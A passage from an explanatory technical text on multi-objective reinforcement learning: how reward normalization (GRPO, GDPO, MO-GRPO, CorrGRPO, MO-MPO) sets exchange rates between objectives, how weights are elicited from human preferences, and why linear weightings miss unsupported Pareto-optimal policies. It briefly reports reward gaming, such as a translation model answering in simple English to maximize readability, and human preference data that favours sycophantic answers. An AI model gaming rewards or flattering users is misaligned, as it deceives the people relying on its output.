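| Fixed limits of 60 parcels and 40 kWh | 1.50 | A | 1.50 | A |

An engineer could compute the ranges over Pareto-optimal routes only, which excludes E. This doesn't help if the new route instead delivers 41 parcels for 30 kWh. That route is Pareto-optimal, because no other route delivers 41, and it lowers λ to 31/29, or about 1.07, so A wins again.

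Fixed limits don't depend on the list of routes. The table's last row uses a van capacity of 60 parcels and a battery capacity of 40 kWh. But if the owner fitted a 20 kWh battery, λ would double to 3 and the robot would switch from route A to route B, even though the four routes would use as much energy as before.

Engineers often don't know the range of each objective before training, so many estimate the scale from the agent's own experience and update it as they go. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* describes earlier methods that rescaled learning targets in this way so that tasks with different reward sizes would count equally. If the scale is a running standard deviation, λ can change when the agent's behavior does. A robot that tries all four routes equally often has λ = 3.49. If it then takes only B and D, which differ by 20 parcels and 5 kWh, the ratio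 of the two standard deviations becomes 20/5 = 4, however often it takes each one. At λ = 4, B and D tie. Whenever the robot takes only two routes, and one delivers more parcels but uses more energy, equal weights on the rescaled objectives produce a tie. A slightly larger weight on energy then selects the route that uses less energy, whatever the amounts.

The weights also depend on whether the engineer measures variation per step or per route. A robot that uses between 0.9 and 1.1 kWh every hour has a small hourly standard deviation, even if its total energy use differs by 9 kWh between routes. Dividing by that small deviation gives energy a very large weight.

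Fixed normalization statistics stop the drift. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a medical question-answering model on rewards for correctness, usefulness, expert rules, user feedback and formatting. Its "Reference-Frozen Normalization" uses fixed statistics to put all the rewards on one scale, so the choice of reference data sets the exchange rates. The method also adjusts the weights during training according to difficulty, risk and overlap between rewards, so the final rates still change, but by a rule that the developers wrote. An expert's return on each objective could also serve as the reference, as in the MORAL algorithm, which the next section covers.

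### Scaling within a group of answers

GRPO normalizes rewards within a small group of answers to the same question. It first adds up each answer's weighted rewards, then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes the order of these steps. For each reward separately, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up. It rescales these sums across the batch of questions so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards.

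Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The first answer gets 0 on both rewards. If the second gets 1 on one reward, the totals are (0, 1), and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second gets 1 on both, the totals are (0, 2), but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. GDPO also gives ±0.71 in the first case, where only one reward differs between the answers, but it gives ±1.41 in the second, where both differ. It therefore gives a larger advantage to an answer that is better on both rewards than to one that is better on only one.

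*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always leaves only the sign of the difference in reward. GRPO would lose the size of the difference even with a single reward. A simpler remedy is to subtract the average without dividing, which gives advantages of ±0.5 for rewards of (0, 1) and ±1 for (0, 2).

Information is lost in a different way when answers earn different rewards but the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO always gives such answers the same advantage, while scaling each reward separately generally gives them different ones. Liu and colleagues offer an example with three answers, where one reward is (1, 1, 0), the other is (0, 0, 1), and all totals are 1. But with equal weights GDPO can't separate these answers either, because the scaled rewards,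 (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel.

Suppose one of four answers is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is neither correct nor short. If correctness and brevity each earn a reward of 1, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO treats the first three answers alike. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the short ones 0.37, because only one answer in the group is correct while two are short. But a developer who sets equal weights on the raw rewards has judged a correct long answer and a short wrong one equally good. GRPO preserves that trade-off, while GDPO replaces it with one that depends on how rare each success is in the group.

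*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed scaling each reward within the group, without the final step across the batch. The paper measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. In GRPO, if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. After separate scaling, both are 0.71. The paper also proves that changing a reward's unit or zero point does not change how its method ranks answers, and that GRPO lacks this property.

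One test of MO-GRPO was translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, and GRPO increased it at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a model based on Llama 3.2 and trained with GRPO answered in simple English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6 per cent of comparisons, against 68.8 per cent after training with MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also did better than GRPO with the two other base models. Giving the rewards equal influence suited this task because a good translation needs to be both accurate and readable, but MO-GRPO would also have given them equal influence if one had been a minor preference.

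### GDPO's results on tools, mathematics and code

For the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question, and averaged the results of five runs. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard set of tool-calling problems. The "no division" row shows the variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide.

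| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO, no division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO, by a smaller margin on the larger model. Without the division, the small model never learned the format, so a more finely graded signal wasn't enough by itself. But GDPO changed both the number of distinct advantages and the relative weight of format and tool calls. GRPO used the raw scales, where correct format was worth 1 point and the gap between the worst and best tool calls was worth 6. Running GRPO with a heavier weight on format would help show which change mattered.

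The mathematics experiments used 16 answers per question and gave each answer 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was easier to earn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, models reached nearly the full length score within about 100 training steps, and their correctness dropped at first. Models trained with GDPO recovered more of the lost correctness than those trained with GRPO. The smallest model's correctness began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

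Liu and colleagues describe GDPO as consistently better than GRPO, and it did produce fewer over-long answers in all 15 combinations of three models and five test sets. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. On AIME, a hard competition set, the length reward reduced accuracy.

| Model and length reward | Untrained: accuracy / over-long | GRPO: accuracy / over-long | GDPO: accuracy / over-long |
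|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, length reward only if correct | 55.4% / 85.6% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, all three models gave much shorter responses after training but solved somewhat fewer AIME problems, whichever method Liu and colleagues used. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much accuracy one would give up for shorter responses, and normalization doesn't determine that.

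Liu and colleagues trained models on programming problems with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for staying within the length limit, which only fully correct programs could earn. Models trained with GDPO passed a larger share of tests than those trained with GRPO on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods led to about the same share of tests passed, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer errors and their answers exceeded the length limit less often.

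### Why lowering the length weight did so little

Liu and colleagues then tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight on length. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME moved by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two objectives, since a model tends to collect the easy reward first.

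The exchange rate between the rewards is another possible explanation. Suppose a model's short answer is right with probability p and its long answer is right with probability q. With a length weight of w, the short answer's expected reward is p + w and the long answer's is q, so the long answer earns more only if q − p is greater than w. At w = 0.5, the long answer has to be more likely to be correct by over 50 percentage points, which is probably rare. At w = 0.25, the difference has to be over 25 points, which is probably true of more problems.

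GRPO's scaling can also cancel the weight. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, only the length reward varies within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes w, so any positive weight gives the same push towards short answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that received an extra reward for predictions. When the extra reward accounted for most of the variation within a group, changing its coefficient over a tenfold range produced no trend, and training collapsed every time.

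Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct, which worked better than reweighting (last row of the AIME table). GDPO's accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4, while the share of over-long answers stayed far below its original level. With this condition, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers under both methods.

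In the simple model above, a short answer now earns p(1 + w) on average, so a long answer earns more if q > p(1 + w). For a hard problem with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the short answer earns more under the plain sum even at w = 0.25 (0.35 against 0.30), but the long answer earns more under the conditioned reward even at w = 1 (0.30 against 0.20). If all the answers to a question are wrong, they all earn zero, so training doesn't push the model toward shorter wrong answers. The conditioned reward is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and length, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct.

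### Rare differences count for more

Scaling within groups also changes the exchange rate from one question to the next. Take a reward that is 0 or 1, and suppose k of the G answers in a group earn it. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes. After division, the gap between earning the reward and missing it is the inverse of this number. With 16 answers, the gap is 2 if eight earn the reward and about 4.1 if only one does, or if only one doesn't. (The version of the standard deviation in Liu and colleagues' example divides by G − 1, which gives 1.94 and 4.0.)

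Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format, eight are correct, and the one badly formatted answer is among the correct ones. The scaled rewards give that answer +1 for correctness and −3.87 for format, a total of −2.87. A wrong answer in the right format gets −1 and +0.26, a total of −0.74. Both answers score 1 point in the plain sum, but GDPO pushes the correct one down almost four times as hard. The penalty for a single badly formatted answer grows as the model gets better at the format, until all 16 answers have the right format and the format reward has no effect. If the grader marked that one answer's format as bad by mistake, the answer gets the same large penalty.

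*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes a correction, SA-MRPO, for rewards that a model already nearly maximizes. It keeps the separate scaling and multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average, rescaled so that its lower bound is 0 and its upper bound is 1. If the rest of the batch looks like the group above and γ = 1, the format weight shrinks to 0.06 and the correctness weight to 0.5. The correct answer then gets +0.26 and the wrong one −0.48. The exchange rate therefore depends on how well the model is doing on each reward, as well as on the variation within each group.

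Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the policy that training produces. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, the division shifted the calculated end point by up to 0.19 for a reward that included a bonus for diverse answers. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculation at group sizes of four and eight.

### Replications, and rescaling only the total

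Later comparisons support part of the case for GDPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* trained a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model on correctness and a stricter length reward, and averaged accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems. GDPO reached 42.6 per cent and GRPO 33.2, so GDPO's advantage held up in a separate implementation. But the model scored 47.8 per cent before this training, and 49.9 with SA-MRPO. GDPO's answers were shorter, averaging 487 tokens against 856 for SA-MRPO and 2,212 for the model before training. The results again reflect different trade-offs between accuracy and length as well as different algorithms.

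*Two is better than one* (2026) compared the two ways of scaling on a 1.5B model, with everything else the same. Accuracy stayed near its peak during training with separate scaling, but peaked early and drifted down with a plain combination. Verma (2026) had less success. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, the chapter on GDPO is titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed" (each channel is one reward). When a model exploits a reward with several objectives, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness, much as Liu and colleagues did with the length reward.

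Scaling each reward separately also doesn't stop a good score on one from outweighing a bad score on another, which can happen in any weighted sum. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on caregiving agents, notes that under GDPO an attempt that breaks a safety rule can still get a positive total if its other rewards are high enough.

Other methods, including GRPO, rescale only the total, which preserves the ratios between the rewards. Within a group, GRPO therefore ranks the answers as the designer's weighted sum does. *CorrGRPO* keeps GRPO's numerator but changes the divisor. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so a reward with a large scale dominates it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one accounts for 91 per cent of the total variance. *CorrGRPO* replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend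 on scale, and the divisor in the example falls from 3.94 to 2.32.

*CorrGRPO*'s divisor changes how strongly each question affects training but not how its answers rank, so the ranking can still change if a developer counts energy in megajoules instead of kilowatt-hours. Multiplying every reward by 10 also makes *CorrGRPO*'s advantages ten times as large, because correlations don't grow with the rewards, whereas GRPO's advantages stay the same.

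The paper tested the method on programming with seven rewards, whose weights ran from 0.05 for format to 0.60 for passing all tests. Averaged over four test sets, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. *CorrGRPO* beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. In this test, GDPO's separate scaling of each reward was little better than a plain sum with weights the designers had chosen deliberately.

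### Limits on change instead of weights

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* replaces the weights with unitless limits. In its method, MO-MPO, the designer sets a limit εₖ on how far each objective k may move the policy from its current behavior in one update, measured by KL divergence.

In each update, the agent first estimates Qₖ for each action and objective, which is the reward it expects on that objective from then on. For each objective, it then computes the action probabilities that would improve that objective the most without exceeding the limit. These are proportional to the current probability of each action times exp(Qₖ/ηₖ), where ηₖ is the number that makes the KL divergence equal to εₖ. Finally, the agent fits one new policy to all these sets of probabilities, with a further limit on how much the policy changes overall.

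MO-MPO is invariant to the scale of the rewards because ηₖ adjusts to it. If a designer multiplies one objective's rewards by 20, its Q values and the ηₖ that meets the same limit both become 20 times as large, so Qₖ/ηₖ and the resulting probabilities stay the same. The paper tested this on a small problem with three actions and two objectives. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, an agent trained on the weighted sum chose the best action for the second objective. Multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20 made it switch to the best action for the first. MO-MPO chose the same action in both cases.

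The 2020 paper also reported tests on simulated and real robots. The researchers measured each method's set of policies by hypervolume, the size of the region between a poor reference point and the trade-offs the policies achieve. When a simulated humanoid had to run while limiting its effort, MO-MPO had a slightly larger hypervolume than the weighted sum, 5.9 million against 5.0 million. When the researchers multiplied the effort penalty by 10, the gap widened to 69 million against 26 million. On a task of imitating recorded human movement, with five objectives that mostly agreed, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume. The researchers argue that this came from policies that gave one objective too much or too little priority, and that MO-MPO's movements looked more like the recordings.

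The ratio between the limits expresses a preference, much as a ratio of weights does, and for small limits it translates into an exchange rate. In that case ηₖ is about σₖ/√(2εₖ), where σₖ is the standard deviation of Qₖ over the actions the current policy takes. Each objective therefore acts as if it had a weight of √(2εₖ)/σₖ, and for the delivery robot

λ ≈ √(ε₂/ε₁) × (σ₁/σ₂),

with parcels as objective 1 and energy as objective 2. If the robot currently takes its four routes equally often and the limits are equal, λ is about 3.49, the same as after dividing by standard deviations. If it also takes the useless fifth route equally often, λ drops to about 1.25 for that update. To double λ, the owner has to make the energy limit four times as large.

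## How can weights be derived from what people prefer?

Dividing rewards by their ranges or standard deviations sets an exchange rate without input from the robot's owner. The owner could instead state the rate or make choices that reveal it. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for achieving less on another. For the robot, that gain is λ, the number of extra parcels that make up for using one more kilowatt-hour.

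### What "equally important" means

Suppose the owner says that parcels and energy are equally important. This statement is consistent with more than one set of weights. One engineer measures energy in kilowatt-hours and gives each objective a weight of 1, so λ is 1 and the robot takes route A. Another engineer assumes the owner was thinking of the full ranges, so that cutting energy from 10 kWh to 1 is worth as much as going from 10 parcels to 40. This amounts to dividing each objective by its range, so λ is 3.33 and the robot takes route B.

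In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) call the question of how much someone prefers one measure to another "inadequately defined". The usual model in decision analysis scores an option as w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ typically runs from 0 at the worst level of objective i to 1 at the best. The weight wᵢ is therefore the gain in score from moving objective i from its worst level to its best, and it has no meaning until those levels are specified.

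Swing weighting specifies the levels of each objective in the question. The owner imagines a route that is worst on both objectives, delivering 10 parcels for 10 kWh, and decides which objective to move to its best level first. If the owner picks parcels, that swing gets 100 points. The owner then rates the other swing, from 10 kWh to 1, on the same scale. A rating of 60 gives 3.33 points per parcel and 6.67 per kilowatt-hour, so λ is 2 and route A scores highest. With any rating above 75, route B scores highest. Route D scores highest only if the owner picks the energy swing first and rates the parcel swing below about 83.

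Parnell and two colleagues used this kind of weighting to help the US Army rank about 100 installations before the base closures of 2005. When several people must agree on the weights, Parnell and Trainor ask each person to spread 100 points over the swings, let those with unusual answers explain them, and then have everyone vote again. If people still disagree, Parnell and Trainor check whether the disagreement changes the preferred option. Often it doesn't, just as the robot takes route B at any λ between 2.5 and 4.

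### Errors in stated trade-offs

Adding the useless route E widens the energy range much more than the parcel range, so an owner whose λ is 3.33 should now rate the energy swing about 2.8 times as high as the parcel swing. An owner who still says the two are equally important gets route A instead of B.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that people tended to give an attribute the same importance rating when its range changed. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of Fischer's comparisons, about job offers with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. The wider vacation range should have doubled the weight on vacation relative to salary, but the ratings didn't change. Someone who rates the salary and vacation ranges equally important in both cases values a vacation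 day at $1,000 in the first and $500 in the second. Swing weights came closer to the required doubling, as did direct trade-offs, in which people adjusted one range until it mattered as much as the other. Keeney had already called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake" in a 1992 book.

Asking people how much they would pay for something, instead of how important it is, doesn't remove the error. In a 1995 study that Baron cites, people would pay on average only 20 per cent more for a car safety device that cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. At a constant rate per unit of risk reduction, they would have paid three times as much.

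Baron asked 53 people, mostly students, about trading travel time against the price of a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. Their answers implied that an hour was worth 1.8 to 2 times as much for the television in all four versions of the question. The value of an hour also depended on the form of the question. The typical answer implied about $16 an hour when people said how much more they would pay for a $90 CD player to save an hour of travel, but about $40 when they said how long they would travel to get a $110 player for $90.

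He suggests showing people their inconsistencies and asking them to resolve them. When he and his colleagues tried this in a study of health preferences, participants had no serious objection, and different ways of measuring the same preference agreed more often afterwards. The robot's owner could rate the swings over all four routes, then again over just A and B, and revise the answers if they give different values of λ. The revised answers would be consistent, but two people who start from different questions may still settle on different rates.

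### Choices between routes

The owner may find it easier to choose between two routes than to rate swings. Each choice limits λ. If the owner prefers B to A, and B to D, then

30 − 6λ > 40 − 10λ, so λ > 2.5

30 − 6λ > 10 − λ, so λ < 4.

These two choices are enough to select B from the four routes. If the routes may change later, the engineer can narrow the range for λ by asking the owner about imaginary routes. A route with 43 parcels for 10 kWh delivers 13 more parcels than B for 4 kWh more, or 3.25 parcels per extra kilowatt-hour. If the owner still prefers B, λ is between 3.25 and 4. Asking the owner to choose between B and E would not narrow the range, because B is better on both objectives and anyone should choose it.

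Choices can also show that no λ fits. Suppose the owner prefers C to both B and D:

20 − 5λ > 30 − 6λ, so λ > 10

20 − 5λ > 10 − λ, so λ < 2.5.

An engineer who had asked only about B and C would have concluded that λ is above 10 and sent the robot along D, which the owner likes less than C. Asking more questions than are needed to estimate λ is therefore useful, because the extra answers test whether a fixed exchange rate fits the owner's preferences. The owner may have a good reason for choosing C, such as a battery that holds only 5.5 kWh and a promise to deliver at least 15 parcels. Preferences like these need a non-linear utility function. But the owner may also have answered carelessly, so most methods that learn weights from choices allow for mistakes.

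### Updating the weights after each choice

The usual way to allow for mistakes in people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability of choosing one option over another as 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, each option has a probability of one half, and a large difference makes a mistake unlikely.

The engineer can apply Bayes' rule by starting with a probability for each possible λ and, after every choice, multiplying it by the probability of that choice under that λ. In the table, λ is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and all five are equally likely at the start.

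| λ | After the owner chooses B over A | After B over D as well | After both choices, with rewards ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 29.4% | 58.2% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 0.4% | 17.7% |

The average λ after both choices is about 3.3, which selects B. In the last column, the rewards are divided by 10, so every score difference is ten times smaller. Under the model, the owner's choices are then nearly random, so the same two choices barely change the estimate of λ. The overall size of the rewards therefore determines how reliable the owner is assumed to be.

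*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of updating while the agent trains. It first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the expert's behavior. The agent then trains on a weighted sum of these reward functions, using the average of all the weights that are still plausible. At intervals, a person sees two of the agent's recent runs and picks one, and the algorithm updates the probabilities of the weights. The algorithm chooses the two runs from many random pairs, picking the pair whose answer should rule out the most weights, whichever run the person prefers.

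When rewards are large, one answer could rule out most of the possible weights, similar to the table's first column of results. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each learned reward by the return of a policy that imitates the expert. This normalization doesn't fix the exchange rate between objectives, because the person's choices can still change the weights. It mainly affects where learning starts and how fast it goes.

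Peschl and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the weights mean. It applies when the weights are positive and sum to 1, the rewards are learned from demonstrations, and training includes an entropy term. The best policy then minimizes a weighted average of its KL divergences from the experts' behavior, as represented by the learned rewards. Each weight therefore indicates how closely the agent should resemble one expert, which is easier to interpret than a rate between two learned rewards with arbitrary scales. The theorem takes the weights as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the questions lead to the right ones. Peschl and colleagues warn that asking only about the agent's own recent runs can lead to a local optimum.

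In MORAL's first experiment, a small grid contains six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A simulated expert preferred the run that saved more people and broke ties in favor of more time at the extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 time steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps there. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also had demonstrations and a hand-written reward for fighting the fire.

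In the second experiment, an agent delivers packages, helps people and cleans tiles, and should avoid breaking vases. The simulated expert preferred whichever run came closer to a fixed ratio of the first three, such as 3:1:1. With 25 comparisons per ratio, most of the trained agents came close to the ratio they were trained for. But this expert compares only proportions, so at a ratio of 1:1:1 it would prefer a run with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a run with 9, 8 and 9. Any weighted sum with positive weights would rank the second run higher. The results therefore show that weights can match a target mix, but not that the method recovers an expert's exchange rates.

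When 10 per cent of the answers were random, the agents' mixes were much further from the targets. The method still did slightly better with 30 per cent random answers than with error-free answers about randomly chosen pairs. Baron's experiment suggests that real people's mistakes are not just random and can push the estimated rate in one direction.

### Weights fitted to preference data for language models

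Developers of language models often have large collections of human choices between two answers. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train separate models that score answers on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. He then fitted the weights to a human preference dataset by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. The units of the scores don't matter, because doubling one principle's scores would halve its fitted weight. The method assumes that the same exchange rates between principles hold for every question and every person in the data.

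Avoiding sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was the only principle with a negative weight. Williams concludes that the answers people chose were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. He notes that a developer could set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new data, although the combined score would then predict people's choices slightly less well. People might not endorse the weights fitted to their choices.

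The fitted weights made little difference to the results. Williams compared the weighted sum with six other ways of combining the scores, including the median and the lowest score. All of them predicted human choices about equally well, and better than a single preference model did. When he trained GPT-2-medium with each combination and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers, the differences were no larger than noise. One possible reason is that some of the principles were strongly correlated, in which case quite different weights rank most answers the same way. The models were small by current standards, and the advantage over a single preference model shrank as the models grew.

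### When neither option is better

All these methods require a choice, but the owner might be unable to say whether B or D is better. Developers often discard such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as information. In its framework, a person compares two runs and can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

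In this model, the person has a separate utility for each objective, and the number of objectives is known. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The score for "the first is better" is half the sum of the utility differences across objectives (first option minus second), and the score for "the second is better" is the negative of that. "Equally good" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of the differences, multiplied by a sensitivity γ.

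Suppose the owner's utilities are the number of parcels and −3 times the energy, and route B scores 20 higher than D on parcels and 15 lower on energy. If γ is 0.2, the constant for "equally good" is 1 and "incomparable" has no added constant, the owner answers "incomparable" about 90 per cent of the time and "B" about 8 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the owner would choose B 99 per cent of the time. The odds of "B" against "D" are the same in both models, so the exchange rate of 3 can still be estimated from the clear answers. The frequency of "incomparable" also indicates how strongly the objectives conflict.

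Drago and colleagues prove that if utilities are linear in known features and the fitting procedure finds the best possible fit, the gap between the person's answer probabilities and the learned ones shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. They also show that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so the procedure can stop at a local optimum instead. The resulting extra error is at most proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", but more data doesn't shrink that limit. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit.

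Even a perfect fit to the comparisons doesn't always identify the objectives. With enough variety in the comparisons, the answers determine the sum of the utilities, so a policy that maximizes the unweighted sum of the learned rewards also maximizes the sum of the true ones. With two objectives, you can't tell from the answers which objective is which, or whether the objectives conflict strongly or the person is quick to say "incomparable". Any policy that is best for some positive weighting of the two learned rewards is still Pareto-optimal for the true ones, but these weightings may miss some trade-offs.

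With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers. Policies trained with nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal, but those trained with very unequal weights may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. With more than three objectives, Drago and colleagues call their own results on identifying the objectives vacuous. An engineer could not recover something like Williams's 12 principles from overall comparisons alone, which is a reason to collect separate judgments on each principle, as Williams did.

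## Which Pareto-optimal policies can no linear weighting reach?

An owner who prefers route C to both B and D can't express that preference with any λ, even though no other route delivers 20 parcels for as little as 5 kWh. A weighted sum misses policies like C because their value vectors lie in a concave part of the Pareto front. If the agent may choose at random between policies and the owner cares only about averages, the owner doesn't need C, because some mix of B and D does at least as well on both objectives.

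### A straight line across the routes

On a chart with energy on the horizontal axis and parcels on the vertical axis, better routes lie towards the top left. Points with the same score, parcels minus λ times energy, lie on a straight line with a slope of λ parcels per kilowatt-hour. Moving the line up without changing its slope raises the score, so the best route for a given λ is the last one the line touches. That route is A when λ is below 2.5, B when λ is between 2.5 and 4, and D when λ is above 4.

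A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The hull of the four routes has corners at D, B, A and C. A sliding line leaves the hull on its upper-left side, which runs from D through B to A, either at a corner or along one of the two edges. C is on the lower-right side, so the line would leave there only if the weights rewarded using energy and penalized delivering parcels. For λ between 2.5 and 4, C has the lowest score of the four.

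No route dominates C, because A and B use more energy and D delivers fewer parcels. But C never has the highest score under weights w₁ for parcels and w₂ for energy, where neither is negative and at least one is positive. The scores of B and D average 20w₁ − 3.5w₂, while C scores 20w₁ − 5w₂. If w₂ is positive, the average is higher than C's score, so B or D must beat C. If w₂ is zero, B beats C by 10w₁. The same argument rules out any policy whose value vector is dominated by an average of other policies' value vectors.

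C would have to improve a good deal to win under any weighting. The straight line from D to B passes through 26 parcels at 5 kWh, so C would still lose under every weighting with 25 parcels. With 27, it would win for λ between 3 and 4.25.

Normalization doesn't help either, because dividing by a range or a standard deviation only changes λ, and C loses at every λ.

A policy is supported if it is best under at least one weighting, and a Pareto-optimal policy that is not best under any weighting is unsupported. COIN-OR's *Bicriteria Solve*, the documentation for an open-source solver, uses the same term when it describes finding all the supported outcomes by solving a sequence of problems with weighted sums. A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every weighting. For the robot, A, B and D form such a set. An owner with a fixed exchange rate loses nothing if C is left out,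 so unsupported policies only matter to people whose preferences aren't linear.

The limitation was already well known in engineering when Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for it in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They note that weighted sums find points from all parts of the Pareto set only when the Pareto curve is convex, which here means that it bulges towards the better outcomes. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, notes that the choice of scalarization affects access to unsupported regions, the parts of the Pareto set that no weighted sum can reach.

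### Deep Sea Treasure

Peter Vamplew and colleagues brought the point into reinforcement learning and designed a test problem, Deep Sea Treasure, in which weighted sums fail badly. An earlier section used a small version with three treasures. The full version has ten, which lie on the seabed in a 10 by 11 grid. A submarine starts in the top-left corner and can move up, down, left or right, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one move to reach, and the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19. The two objectives are to maximize the treasure's value and to minimize the number of moves, and the shortest path to each treasure is Pareto-optimal.

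Only the nearest and farthest treasures are supported. Going to the farthest instead of the nearest adds 123 points of treasure and 18 moves, or about 6.8 points per move. The submarine should take the nearest treasure if a move counts for more than 6.8 points, and the farthest if it counts for less. The treasure worth 50, which takes 14 moves, has the same problem as route C, because the straight line between the two extremes passes through about 90 points at 14 moves.

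In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained submarines with treasure weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Linear sums led to two of the ten optimal policies, while Chebyshev scalarization, a non-linear formula explained in a later section, led to eight. With linear sums, the seven treasure weights from 0.4 to 1 always led to the farthest treasure, and the four from 0 to 0.3 always led to the nearest. This split can be calculated in advance. The agents discounted later rewards by 0.9 per move, so the farthest treasure was worth 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.65, and the nearest was worth 1 with a time penalty of 1. The farthest treasure therefore has the higher weighted sum when the treasure weight is above about 0.30. Finer steps would have located this boundary more precisely without adding a third policy.

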